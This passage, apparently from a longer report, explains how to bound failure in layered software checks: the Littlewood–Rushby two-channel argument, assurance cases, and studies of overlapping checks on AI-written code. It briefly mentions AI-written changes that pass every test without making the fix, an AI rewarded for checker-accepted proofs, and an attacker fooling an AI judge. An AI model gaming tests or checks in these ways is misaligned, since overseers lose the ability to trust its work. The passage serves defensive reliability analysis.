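Computers are much faster now, and a team might run billions of tests on a small function. Butler and Finelli's argument still applies if each test takes real time, as on an aircraft, or if nobody can reliably tell whether each result is right. It is less of an obstacle for many ordinary uses. To find out whether its checks miss fewer than one faulty program in a thousand, a team needs about 3,000 faulty programs, which is demanding but possible.

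### A tested layer and a proved layer

If one layer is simple enough to prove correct, there is a better way to combine the numbers. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010) examines a problem from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and might contain no design faults.

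Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and let q be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning it would fail on at least one possible demand. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better. Their argument has three steps.

1. The reactor is unprotected only if A and B both fail. Since B can fail only if it is imperfect, the chance of this is at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
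2. B's imperfection is a fact about B as a whole and does not vary from one demand to the next. Learning that A failed on this demand therefore does not change the chance that B is imperfect.
3. The probability of joint failure is therefore at most p × q.

A demand that is hard for A is often hard for B too, so multiplying their failure rates is not legitimate in the same way. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by assuming the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

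For example, imagine 1,000 systems built in the same way as B, of which 999 never fail and one is imperfect. If A fails on one demand in 1,000, then A and the imperfect system both fail on at most one demand in 1,000. Averaged over all 1,000 systems, the probability that both A and B fail on a demand is at most one in a million. But the power station has only one of these systems, and if it is the imperfect one, the failure rate could be 1,000 times the average.

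Nobody knows p and q exactly, and this uncertainty can bring dependence back. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the whole project was done well, in which case p and q are both 0.0001, or badly, in which case both are 0.01. The average of each is 0.00505, and multiplying the averages gives 0.0000255. The correct figure is the average of the two products,

½ × 0.0001² + ½ × 0.01² ≈ 0.00005,

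which is about twice as high. Evidence that one layer is bad makes the assessor think worse of the other. This is the covariance problem again, except that what varies is the quality of the project instead of the difficulty of the faults.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that this dependence comes mainly from faults common to both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement. They put all of it into one number, C, the probability that such a fault exists, and assume that the whole system then always fails. The bound becomes approximately

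C + p × q,

where p and q are now the assessor's average estimates. With C at one in 100,000 and the other two at one in 1,000 each, the total is 1.1 in 100,000. C contributes ten elevenths of this. Making both systems ten times better would reduce the total only to about 1.0 in 100,000.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI judge backed by a sandbox proved to stop programs from opening files outside one folder. If the judge misses 5% of harmful programs and the sandbox has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the share of harmful programs that get past both would be at most 0.05% plus C. An attacker who learned to fool the judge every time would raise p to 1, but q would still limit the risk. The sandbox counts as perfect only if it stops the harm in question, so one that lets a program do the same damage over the network is imperfect, however good its proof is.

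A valid proof still leaves q above zero. Littlewood and Rushby expect most of the remaining doubt to come from wrong formal specifications and from gaps between what people proved and what runs. They suggest an assessor could put the chance that the proof tool accepted a false theorem at one in 10,000 or less. The false Lean proofs of 2026 were written to exploit bugs, so they don't refute that figure for proofs written in good faith. But the figure would be hard to defend for proofs by an AI model that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts one.

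C may also be much larger when one AI model writes the requirements, the program and the tests. If there is a 1% chance that the model misunderstood the task, the bound is at least 1%, no matter how good the two layers are.

### Assurance cases

Many stacks combine evidence that cannot go into one formula, such as a proof, a set of test results and an expert's opinion. An assurance case arranges such evidence in an argument for a main claim. The argument divides that claim into smaller ones until each has direct evidence, and includes the reasons why the smaller claims together establish the main one.

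The main claim about the library that unpacks files might be that nobody can take over a computer by sending it a malicious archive. That claim could rest on three smaller ones.

1. The proved code never reads or writes outside its own memory. The evidence is the proof.
2. Data from an archive never reaches unproved code. The evidence is a review of how the program handles its input.
3. The runtime behaves as the proof assumes. The evidence is fuzzing and an expert audit.

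If all three claims are true, the data can reach only code that is free of memory overruns. Writing the argument down makes its weak points easier to find. In the Lean version of zlib, the second claim would have been false because the archive parser had no proof, and the third because of the runtime bug. A longer proof of the first claim would not have fixed either problem.

The main claim here needs all three smaller claims to be true, so each one adds doubt, whereas in a stack any layer can catch a fault. If the assessor has 1%, 2% and 5% doubt about the three claims, the chance that at least one is false is at most 8%, whether or not the doubts are independent.

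Bloomfield and Rushby explain how an assurance case can reduce the amount of testing. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, they estimate a chance of about 50% that it will run for another n hours. If an assurance case has already made people 95% confident that the system contains no faults, they can expect about another 10n hours without failure. An airline could start with enough evidence for the first year, when few aircraft are flying, and use that year's experience to support the next.

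Early passengers bear more risk under this plan because there is the least evidence at the start. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable if the risk is low enough from the first day. The method also depends on the 95% figure, which is somebody's judgment. A company that wants to sell its product may judge its own case generously, so Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to challenge each case before anyone relies on it.

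They doubt that developers can make a strong assurance case for a neural network, because nobody understands in enough detail how it works. They also call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They would instead put a simpler system around the AI and base the assurance case on that system. For example, a conventional navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a fixed area, whatever commands the AI gives.

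This works less well if the guard has to recognise things in the world. A self-driving car's guard might check every planned movement against a map of nearby objects, but if the AI that builds the map overlooks a pedestrian, the guard will approve a movement that endangers them. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a second, different AI system, but only to reduce how often the car needs its conventional emergency brakes. They do not rely on the two systems failing independently.

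They also recommend measuring near misses. The safety case for a self-driving car might include a claim that it stays at least a metre away from pedestrians. The car can come closer than that many times without hitting anyone, so engineers can discover a problem long before they have enough accidents to count. They could do the same for a stack of software checks, for example by counting the faults that only the last layer caught.

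Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an existential risk might call for a failure rate of about one in a trillion. They criticise developers who speak of such risks but rely on ordinary testing and teams that try to make the model misbehave. That criticism is justified, given how many trials the 3/n rule requires.

### Measurements of mixed stacks

Few researchers have measured how much different kinds of check overlap on the same items. Yang's experiment measured this for text patterns and AI judges. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) measured it for four kinds of check on 8,918 C++ programs, most of them written by three open AI models. They know of no earlier study of AI-written code that measured how far its checks agree. No published study seems to have put the same faults through all five kinds of check described here.

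Mahmud and colleagues compared two of the methods most closely. Sanitizers monitor a program while it runs and report memory errors and numbers that grow too large to store. A bounded model checker searches for such errors on all inputs, but follows each loop only up to a set limit, which was ten iterations in this study. Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker flagged 1,280, but only 120 were flagged by both.

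The methods can complement each other. One program counted the steps of a loop that could run more than two billion times, too many for its counter to store. The model checker stopped after ten steps and found nothing wrong, but the sanitizers caught the error on three of eight tests.

Most of the disagreement has less encouraging causes. The model checker did not flag 537 of the programs that the sanitizers flagged, but for 438 of those it timed out, could not read the program or stopped with an error. It also flagged 1,160 programs that the sanitizers did not. Many of these would fail only on inputs that the programming problem ruled out, such as a list with a negative number of items.

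The model checker reached a verdict on 219 of the programs that the sanitizers flagged, and it flagged 55% of them. It also reached a verdict on 1,943 of the programs that the sanitizers did not flag, and it flagged 60% of those. Among these programs, its warnings were no more common for those with a confirmed error than for the rest. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough. That is probably true, but two methods can also have little overlap because one of them raises many irrelevant alarms.

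On these data, capture-recapture estimates 657 × 1,280/120 = 7,008 faulty programs, which is impossible because there were only 4,962 programs. The formula assumes that both methods look for the same faults and that every warning is correct. Someone has to establish which warnings are real before overlap can be used to measure coverage.

Other studies combine methods without measuring how many faults get past all of them. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), for example, two doctoral students reviewed AI-written changes to open-source software, which were also checked with static analysis and the projects' tests. The students found that some changes passed every test without making the intended fix.

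Several companies now use a language model to sort the warnings from a static analyser. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that this saves reviewers a lot of work, but the models kept less than the 90% of real bugs that the company in the study wanted. Because the model sees only the analyser's warnings, it cannot find a bug that the analyser missed. The second layer therefore reduces false rejections but adds misses. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that evaluations of such systems measure only the final result, so they don't show how the model responds when the analyser is wrong.

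A company can also count the faults that got past its own stack. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) defines the escape rate as the share of vulnerabilities first discovered after release. If a company finds 95 vulnerabilities before release and five afterwards, the escape rate is 5%. This rate measures how the whole stack performs in real use, and it covers kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. But like the reversal rate in code review, it leaves out faults that nobody has found yet.
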